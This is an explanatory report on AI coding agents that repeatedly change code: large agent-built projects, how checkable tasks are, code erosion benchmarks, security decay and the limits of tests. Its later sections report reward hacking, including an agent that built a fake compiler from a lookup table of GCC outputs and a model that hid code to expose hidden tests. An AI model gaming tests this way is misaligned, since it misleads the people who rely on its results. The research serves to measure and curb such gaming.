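Most attempts in such a search lead nowhere. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve, each with 100 rounds. The chain of edits leading from the starting program to the best one was typically only six edits long for mathematical problems and four for programming contests. Adjusting numbers was the most common kind of edit, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. A human programmer who worked like this would be very expensive,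 but the method can still pay off if attempts are cheap and the evaluator recognizes the few good ones. (It sometimes doesn't, and several programs with better public scores did worse on hidden tests.)

Someone also has to work out what to measure. Writing a first evaluator may be quick, but finding out what it fails to measure can take much longer. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's original announcement of the system, says the company set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), about how people use the system for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

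### A compiler and a translation

AlphaEvolve typically works on up to a few hundred lines of code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a far larger project from early 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch, without internet access. Each agent ran in an endless loop. It claimed a task by writing a small file, made its changes, merged them with the others' work, and then started a new session with no memory of the last one.

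The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. It produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. At one point all 16 agents got stuck compiling Linux. Because it was a single huge task, they kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the result didn't work, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. This method needs a trusted compiler for comparison, and a team building a new kind of program would have no equivalent.

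The finished compiler had serious weaknesses. Even with all its optimizations turned off, GCC produced more efficient programs. The new compiler also still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of its limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, called the compiler "a competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by Willison.

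In the translation project, agents had an even better checker. Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, often crashed and leaked memory, partly because it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many mistakes in managing memory. Bun's creator estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated its 535,496 lines in 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

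Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For the full translation, one agent rewrote each file and two others looked for faults. Bun's tests, which contained over a million individual checks, were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. Sumner merged the translation only after all the tests passed, with none skipped or deleted.

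The agents worked mostly unattended, but Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing a folder undid one another's work, so Sumner banned the commands that caused this. Later, agents wrote long comments defending doubtful workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

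The new version had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now didn't), all of which Bun's team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One example is the assertion, which checks that something is true while the program runs. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the Rust assertion that the agents used skips it in the released program. If that code also did something besides the check, the released program no longer did it.

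About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly. Still, Anthropic has used the translated Bun in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed". Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has a reason to make the project look good, but outsiders have plenty of chances to find faults in a program with 22 million downloads a month.

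Gergely thinks other teams could repeat Bun's rapid AI-assisted rewrite in Rust if they have a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work, and an extremely robust test suite, which many codebases lack (*What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

### Why it matters who can check the work

Redwood Research found that AI can manage far longer tasks when the work is easy to check. It argues that this is because AI companies can more easily use reinforcement learning on such tasks, and because the agent can check its own work as it goes. For example, the agent can write tests, see what fails and keep making repairs.

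Checking during the work is especially helpful on long tasks, which offer many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without a checker, it gets all 50 right only about 8% of the time. If a perfect checker lets it try each step up to three times, its chance of success becomes

$$(1 - 0.05^3)^{50} \approx 0.99.$$

Real agents gain less than this, because checkers miss errors and an agent that has failed a step once is more likely to fail it again. But even an imperfect checker can let an agent recover from many mistakes that would otherwise make it fail, though recovering takes extra time.

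Redwood Research divides tasks into three groups:

- **The agent can check the work itself.** It can time the revenue report and compare the totals.
- **Only the trainer can easily check it.** A company might train a model on an old bug by giving it the customer's complaint, but hide the tests that programmers wrote when they fixed it. The hidden tests can reward a good answer, but the agent can't use them to find its mistakes.
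- **It is hard for anyone to check.** One example is whether a new design will make the billing program easier to change in two years.

Redwood Research believes, from experience with the models rather than measurement, that AI's performance drops much more between the first two groups than between the last two. If so, checks that an agent can use while it works matter more than checks that only help to train it.

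Part of that experience came from two large software projects, each of which would have taken people three to 30 years of work. After one to two hours of written guidance, the agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. The agents sometimes chose poor priorities or stopped too early. Their code was low quality, and they needed reminders to continue and to tidy it up. Redwood Research kept the projects' identities private, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

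The agents did much worse on a research task where the goal was to improve something experts had already optimized. They made a few days' to slightly over a week's worth of progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The result was easy to check, but progress required good new ideas, and checking can reject bad ideas without helping the agent think of better ones.

In the spring, Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. It expected the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. The Bun translation, which would have taken about three years of human work, fits the 50% prediction, but an expert supervised the work. One success also can't show that half of such projects succeed, especially since people are more likely to write about successes than failures.

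### How much ordinary maintenance has a checker?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary software maintenance an agent could do and check by itself. The projects above probably aren't representative, because in most of them the agents could check their work against something close to a known correct answer. They could compare the new compiler with GCC and the new Bun with the old one. Maintenance often changes what a program is supposed to do, and then the old version can't be used to check the changed behavior.

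| Task at the billing firm | What a computer can check | What may still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Make the revenue report faster | The time it takes, and that the totals stay the same | Whether the faster code is too messy |
| Combine the two late-fee functions | That bills and reminders stay the same | Whether the code is easier to understand |
| Update a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) | That the existing tests still pass | Whether anything outside the tests has changed |
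| Correct a bill that a customer has disputed | That the program now produces the agreed amount | What the right amount is |
| Add a discount for early payment | That bills follow the written rules | Whether the rules are what the firm wants |

Redwood Research thinks that little AI research is both easy to check and possible without many new ideas, because most of it takes expensive experiments or research taste. Building tools and making programs more efficient come closer to meeting both conditions. Some ordinary software, such as systems in which many computers have to coordinate, is also hard to improve in small steps even when tests exist.

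More optimistic people reply that an agent can build a missing checker. In a guide to large translation projects, Anthropic (2026) describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs team, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Krieger had no test suite that worked for both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through each and compared the results. Agents fixed the differences until all seven scenarios matched. Claude then designed broader tests and ran them four nights in a row, repairing what broke. These tests caught small problems that the seven scenarios had missed.

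Anthropic also recommends testing the checker, which should pass the original program and fail a deliberately broken copy. The billing firm could change a late fee from 5% to 50% in one place and see whether any test fails. If none does, its tests can miss errors in that part of the program. Redwood Research suggests having several AIs write separate sets of tests, so that a mistake in one set is less likely to ruin the whole project.

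This reply is convincing when an older program already does the right thing, as Krieger's did. It also applies to maintenance that shouldn't change a program's behavior, such as the first three tasks in the table. Preparing the tests and environment may still take a lot of work. Carlini spent more effort on them than on anything else, even though the compiler's agents had excellent public test suites to start from.

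The case for repeated code improvement by AI is less convincing when the desired behavior is new. Suppose a customer pays half a bill on time and the other half late. The late fee could apply to the whole bill or only to the late half. An agent can write a test for either rule, but a person has to decide which one the firm wants. After that, the test can check every later change to that part of the program. A firm that keeps writing down such decisions can therefore hand over more of its maintenance over time, without having to answer the same questions again.

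## What happens to a codebase that AI keeps changing?

When the billing firm's agent pasted in a third copy of the late-fee function, the code got messier but every test still passed. Experiments now show how often agents make their own code worse, but the results differ on how much harder this makes the next change.

### A benchmark built from successive requests

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models build 36 programs in stages. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output in large quantities.) Each program has three to eight stages, called "checkpoints", for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent reads a description of what the program should now do and extends the code it wrote earlier. Most coding benchmarks instead start every task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own bad decisions.

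One of the programs searches code. At the first checkpoint, it only has to find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through the program at the start will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

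The descriptions cover only what goes into the program and what comes out, so the agent decides how to organize the code. It never sees the tests, and it starts each checkpoint in a new session, with its files but no memory of why it wrote them that way. These conditions are harder than those in most real projects, where an agent can run the existing tests and may have notes from earlier sessions.

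### How to measure erosion

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay, structural erosion and verbosity. Structural erosion is the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity ($CC$), which counts the independent paths through a function. This is roughly one plus the number of places where the function makes a choice, such as "if the invoice is overdue". Each function $f$ gets a "complexity mass" that also depends on its number of lines of code, $SLOC$:

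$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}.$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions:

$$\text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

Suppose the billing program had only three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a late fee | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
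| Write a payment reminder | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Produce an invoice | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

Only the invoice function is above 10, so erosion is 60/100, or 0.6. Now the firm wants a discount for early payment, which takes 11 lines and four choices. If the agent adds them to the invoice function, that function's mass rises to 16 × 6 = 96, and erosion rises to 96/136, or 0.71. If the agent writes a separate discount function instead, customers get the same bills, but erosion falls to about 0.51.

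The cutoff at 10 makes this a crude measure. Splitting the invoice function into two functions, each with a complexity of 6, would reduce erosion to zero even if the split made the code harder to follow.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{wasteful lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}.$$

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both. An automated checker finds the wasteful lines using 137 rules, which flag habits such as creating a variable that is used only once. If a 200-line program has 40 wasteful lines and 50 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.4.

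### What 15 models did to their own code

No model solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best by the strictest standard, solving 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Under that standard, a checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for it and for every earlier checkpoint.

That figure makes the programs sound more broken than they were. GPT 5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints if old tests don't count, and 66.8% if only behavior the description explicitly mentions counts. Many of its failures were therefore on unusual cases that the agent had to work out for itself. One early mistake could also spoil every later checkpoint.

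Results got worse as the programs grew. Across the models, the pass rate on explicitly described behavior fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold over the same period, even though agents were changing a smaller share of the code each time.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first, the function used a standard Python tool to read the options a user types. By the end, the agent had replaced that tool with handwritten code containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, without ever writing a shared function for them.

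Duplication like this accounts for nearly all of the growth in verbosity. Duplicated structure rose 96%, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more common.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, with up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents' programs | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
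| Share where erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share where verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code in the comparison projects. Hobby projects with few followers had an average erosion of just 0.33, so the gap doesn't seem to come from comparing agents only with polished projects.

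The difference in speed is harder to interpret because a step means something different for each group. For agents, it is a checkpoint, which usually adds a large feature to a small, new program, while for the open-source projects it is the gap between two sampled commits, sometimes in a codebase of two million lines where one bad function hardly changes the average. The share of each group that got worse is less affected by this problem, and for verbosity the two shares are fairly close.

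Better instructions led agents to write cleaner code. One prompt told them to avoid bad habits, including very large functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. It cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Another told agents to plan before coding and to refactor at the end, which cut erosion to 0.29. But the code still usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as before. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved over time with the first prompt.

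The prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by about 12%. GPT 5.5's strict score fell from 29 checkpoints to 18 with the first prompt and 16 with the second, while the other two models that Orlanski and colleagues tested lost at most six checkpoints. Scores this low can easily shift by a few checkpoints between runs, so the loss of correctness is uncertain.

### Models released since

Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund the benchmark, publishes scores for newer models on its page *SlopCode Bench*. The page lists several models at more than one effort level, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

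| Model | Effort | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
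| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best strict score has risen by only three checkpoints since GPT 5.5, to 32 of 196. That is surprisingly little for GPT 6 Astra, which can finish some tasks that take a person about a work week.

Newer models don't always write cleaner code. Anthropic's have improved, from an erosion of 0.76 for Opus 4.7 to 0.70 for Opus 5.5 at the lower effort setting. The higher setting reduces Opus 5.5's erosion much further, to 0.50, but costs about four times as much. Code from OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol, however, is more eroded than code from GPT 5.5. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether newer models' code also decays more slowly.

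GPT 6 Astra's verbosity at the highest setting is below the average for the open-source projects, but short code can still be unpleasant to work with. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains in *Astra for Coding* (2026) that the model crams several instructions onto one line, a problem that neither of the benchmark's measures would detect. Two of its tests took 10% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) than the same tests with normal spacing. Ronacher suspects that training rewards models for using fewer tokens and for finishing long tasks, with little penalty for unreadable code, but the training methods are private.

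### Does the mess make the next change harder?

SlopCodeBench alone can't show whether untidy code makes agents do worse at later checkpoints, because those checkpoints start from larger programs and may be harder regardless of how tidy the code is. Erosion barely predicted whether an agent would pass the next checkpoint's tests (a correlation of −0.02) and was only slightly better at predicting the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Much of the 2.2-fold rise in cost may therefore come from the programs' size, though duplicated code is one reason they are so large.

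A fairer test gives an agent the same task twice, once on code that people wrote and once on code that an agent wrote. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent started once from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results.

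Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code. The gap was four points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, agents succeeded 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% of the time on their own.

Nearly all of this disadvantage came from bugs. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was failing tests for an earlier change when the new task began. Agents almost never repaired such code, and only 1.9% of these cases ended with all the tests passing. When the agent's earlier work passed its tests, the disadvantage disappeared. If we exclude the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved or that couldn't be checked, agents in this group did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

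Agents had little chance to fix their old bugs, because they never saw the tests and nobody told them that anything was wrong. A firm that runs its whole test suite after every change would catch many of these bugs before the agent built on them. On this evidence, messy code is a smaller risk for such a firm than SlopCodeBench suggests. But these were short sequences in small projects, and the developers' changes typically involved 17 lines. People had still written most of the code around each task, and messy code that does no harm after two changes could do a lot of harm after 50.

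Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code was usually harder for agents to work on, even when it passed its tests. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. They then asked an agent to fix an issue in the resulting code. Agents succeeded less often on the agent-written code than on the original in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points, and more often in three. The average gap was largest for refactoring tasks, at about eight points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about four.

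Small differences in how the rewritten code handled errors and unusual input predicted when it would cause trouble, but standard measures of its complexity didn't. Suppose the billing program's original function stops with an error if an invoice has no due date, while the agent's version treats the invoice as not yet due. Every existing test passes. Months later, another agent writes code that relies on the error to find incomplete invoices, and it finds none. Among cases where only one of the two versions led to success, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high when the rewritten code differed in this way.

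This explains only some of the gap. An AI judge traced the later failure to such a difference in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and about three quarters remained unexplained. The final tests also came from the original projects, so they may have penalized code that handled an error sensibly but not as the developers had.

In both experiments, over two or three changes, agents had more trouble with code that behaved wrongly than with complicated code, so the findings are closer than the headline results suggest. Pan and colleagues used newer models, and their tests caught more of the wrong behavior before the next task began, which could account for much of the difference in headline results. No people worked on the agents' code in either experiment, and a person may find a 240-line function much harder to read than an agent does.

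### Security after repeated revisions

Ordinary tests can miss security flaws, because a program can do everything its users want and still let in an attacker. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with 10 pieces of C and Java code in which experts and automatic tools had found no flaws. They gave each one to GPT-4o, asked for an improvement, and fed the result back in with a similar request, for 10 rounds, without correcting or rejecting anything along the way. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions.

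The code had an average of 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

| What the prompt asked for | Different flaws found over 10 rounds |
|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Speed and lower memory use | 124 |
| A "better" program, with no details | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

In one case, the model responded to a request for speed by removing a check that kept a program within its own memory. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which had several serious flaws. Requests for better security did the least damage, but the model sometimes added unnecessary layers of encryption and made mistakes where the layers met.

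*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), a later experiment with the same model, followed 96 chains of revisions and found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security. It attributes this to "specification drift", in which the model must balance security against speed, features and tidiness in every round, and gradually drops protections that are only requests in a prompt.

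*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) found instead that code became more secure when five models reviewed and revised their own programs for security. The share of secure programs rose by 6 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1 in the third. One model fixed nearly 8% of the insecure cases in its first round and introduced new flaws in fewer than 1%.

The different starting points may explain much of this conflict. Between a quarter and a third of the programs in the Reflexion experiment were insecure to begin with, so there was plenty to fix. Shukla and colleagues began with code that had no known flaws, so the count could only go up. Suppose that in each round a model removes a fraction $r$ of the existing flaws and adds $a$ new ones. The number of flaws $v$ then changes according to

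$$v_{t+1} = (1 - r)\,v_t + a,$$

and it settles at $a/r$. If $r$ is a fifth and $a$ is 1.45, flawless code would average 2.0 flaws over the first two rounds, 4.8 over the next five, and 6.3 over the last three. These are very close to the measured numbers, although a formula with two adjustable values can easily fit three averages. The flaws would level off at about seven. The same model would *improve* a program that started with 20.

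If this is roughly right, whether another round helps depends on how bad the code already is, and a better model can still damage good code, but only code with fewer flaws than a weaker model would damage. Both experiments that found code getting less secure used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their numbers aren't a good guide to current agents, which can also run security tools as they work.

### Why repeated changes damage code

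An agent usually looks for a small change that will satisfy the current request. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the task was to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer fixed the incompatibility once, at the top of the file, for all the code below, while the agent fixed only the places that the task used. On a later task, the same agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version and failed when it started from its own. A small patch is often sensible for a single request, but a series of them makes the next change harder.

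Agents also copy what they find. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. The team's agent, Codex, reproduced existing patterns in the codebase, including bad ones. Each bad pattern therefore makes more of them likely. If two of the billing program's functions calculate late fees separately, an agent that reads them may well write a third that does the same.

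Agents also lose context between sessions. An agent starting a new session can see what the code does but often not why, so it may undo a decision that had a good reason or work around one whose reason no longer applies. Written notes help, but they go out of date. Lopopolo's team first tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task, and nobody could tell which rules still applied. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that lists more detailed documents for the agent to consult.

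Ronacher left GPT 6 Astra alone for 35 hours to build a version of Python with new features, and let it choose its own methods and keep its own notes. It used about four billion tokens and, despite the notes, produced "absolutely nothing of value". The names of its tasks went from 1, 2 and 3 to labels such as "8b2c2b3". A function it had written mainly for tests, full of unexplained code numbers, began to appear in the working parts of the program. This was one developer's weekend project with a very ambitious goal, so it doesn't show how often such projects fail. Carlini's compiler project, which had excellent tests and more human help, went far better.

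Finally, a request to "improve" code has no natural end. A programmer who sees nothing worth fixing can say so and stop, but a model asked for an improvement every round will usually make a change every round. Once the obvious problems are gone, more of those changes will be unnecessary, like the extra layers of encryption that Shukla and colleagues describe. Keeping only changes that measurably improve the code would prevent this, but "quality" is hard to measure.

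### Decay in human code, and cleaning up

Code written by people also decays. In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of an IBM operating system, began to formulate the laws of software evolution. One is that a program in use has to keep changing or it becomes less and less useful. Another is that a program becomes more complex as it changes, unless somebody works to simplify it. The open-source projects fit this fairly well, since about half became more eroded over their histories and two thirds became more verbose.

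Lehman's exception suggests making clean-up a separate task. The prompts in SlopCodeBench asked agents to write good code while adding a feature, and the feature may have taken priority. OpenAI's team tried separate clean-ups. At first, its engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up with the agents. They then wrote rules, such as using shared functions instead of making new ones for each purpose. Codex now regularly searches the codebase for violations and opens small refactoring pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

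The team also has automatic checks that reject code if it connects parts of the program that should stay separate. This turns some questions of taste into rules a computer can check. The billing firm could add a similar rule that only one function may calculate late fees. The pasted third copy would then fail immediately, even though the bills were right. Such rules work only for problems that someone has already noticed and can describe precisely.

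Lopopolo reports that the approach has worked well so far, and estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. OpenAI sells Codex, and it hasn't published measurements of how the code's erosion or duplication changed after the clean-ups began. The product was only five months old, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

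## Can tests and other automatic checks steer the improvement?

OpenAI's clean-up rules let a computer check a few matters of taste, but any automatic checker is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want from a program. An improvement loop optimizes the proxy, so it helps only while improving the proxy also gives people more of what they want.

### What a checker misses

Tests check only a sample of a program's behavior. Suppose each bill at the billing firm depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is overdue, whether the customer has paid part of it and whether a discount applies. Those facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so 40 tests cover less than 4% of them, even ignoring differences in amounts and dates. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because they measure speed or accuracy only on the cases someone chose. Neither tests nor benchmarks show whether code is readable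 or meets a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Even a big test suite can leave out a whole category of behavior. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran new tests on the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. The compiler passed 97.8% of the tests of individual language features but only 83.3% of a second set, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. For example, it compiled a program that gave three numbers to a function that takes two, which a C compiler should reject. The tests that guided its development checked that valid programs ran correctly, but not that invalid ones produced errors.

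Checkers can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests sometimes reject good solutions, because developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change, so an improvement loop that relies on them will discard some good solutions.

### Honest misses and reward hacking

Suppose an agent speeds up the revenue report by storing old totals, but its code doesn't update them after a refund. This is an honest mistake, and it gets through if no test includes a refund. Now suppose the agent notices that the tests always use the same 50 invoices, and makes the program print the known total for those invoices. This is reward hacking, because the timer shows a huge improvement while the report is as slow as ever for real invoices.

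*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes weak tests, which passively let mistakes through, from reward hacking, in which an agent actively exploits a weakness. The two problems need different remedies. Adding a test with a refund will catch the honest mistake from then on, but an agent that looks for shortcuts may find another one.

Test results alone are often not enough to tell which of the two happened. Zhao and colleagues had agents build 30 programs, including databases and compilers. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many programs, especially large ones, did much worse on the hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs expected to take under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for those expected to take over 25,000.

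Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, but found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

The clearest exploit was a fake C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, saved the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the loop selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

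Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure progress. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

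It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though one company's models were an exception in each. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. Different definitions may explain the conflict, because the *SpecBench* gap also includes ordinary mistakes, which stronger models make less often.

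### How often the score improves and the program doesn't

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, measured this in improvement loops. It is by the same team as *SpecBench*, and Zhao and colleagues reprint it in full as an appendix.

In 43 of the experiment's tasks, an agent tried to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up a larger program that trains an AI model. In the other ten tasks, the agent improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw its scores on a few test cases, and the researchers scored the result on the full set.

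Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each worked in five configurations. One was a plain loop, and in the other four the model sometimes reviewed its own work for signs of reward hacking. The researchers ran every combination three times, for 100 rounds each time.

The visible score improved without any real gain in 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results. For kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a better visible score and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten rounds to 57.8 after 100. The researchers think the early rounds captured most of the real gains, and the loop then increasingly selected changes that only raised the visible score.

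These figures overstate deliberate cheating, because the study counts every visible gain without a real one as reward hacking. An agent might honestly make a kernel faster in a way that doesn't carry over to the larger program. Some kernels may take up so little of the training time that even a big speedup would be lost in measurement noise. But someone who runs such a loop gets a useless change whether or not the agent cheated.

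Having the models review their own work didn't reliably help. In the plain loop, 78.5% of the kernel results were reward hacking by the study's definition. The rate fell to 61.5% when the model had a 15% chance of reviewing its work after each round, but stayed around 80% when the chance was 10% or 20%. The improvement may be luck, since there is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work. Reviews after every new best score cut the rate to 59.1% for kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% for algorithms.

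### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

In ordinary open-source software, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change. In a study from March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the automatic tests. Five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 wrote the pull requests as attempted fixes for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

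Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling them which changes people had written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, and METR counted that rate as a score of 100%. So a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. Some of the rejected code was too long or ignored the project's conventions, but the tests had also missed code that broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

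Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but its data are too noisy to show whether the horizon grows more slowly when judged by maintainers.

The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer can revise a rejected change. METR thinks that better prompts might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Newer agents may also do better. The study favored the AI in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking their own tests. The maintainers' judgment is also an imperfect standard, since they rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted.

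### A simple model of accepting and rejecting changes

A loop can do harm even if its checker is right most of the time. The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. In each round, the agent proposes a good change with probability $p$ or a harmful one with probability $q$. Otherwise, its change makes no difference. The checker accepts good changes at rate $s$ and harmful ones at rate $f$. An accepted good change gains $g$, and an accepted harmful one loses $L$. On average,

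$$\text{net gain per round} = p\,s\,g - q\,f\,L,$$

so the loop helps as long as $p\,s\,g$ is greater than $q\,f\,L$.

Suppose $q$ is 0.2 and the checker accepts 90% of good changes and 25% of harmful ones. A good change gains one unit and a harmful one loses three, perhaps because somebody has to find and undo it months later.

| Chance of a good change ($p$) | Average gain | Average loss | Net gain per round | Share of accepted good and harmful changes that are harmful |
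|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.15 | +0.39 | 8% |
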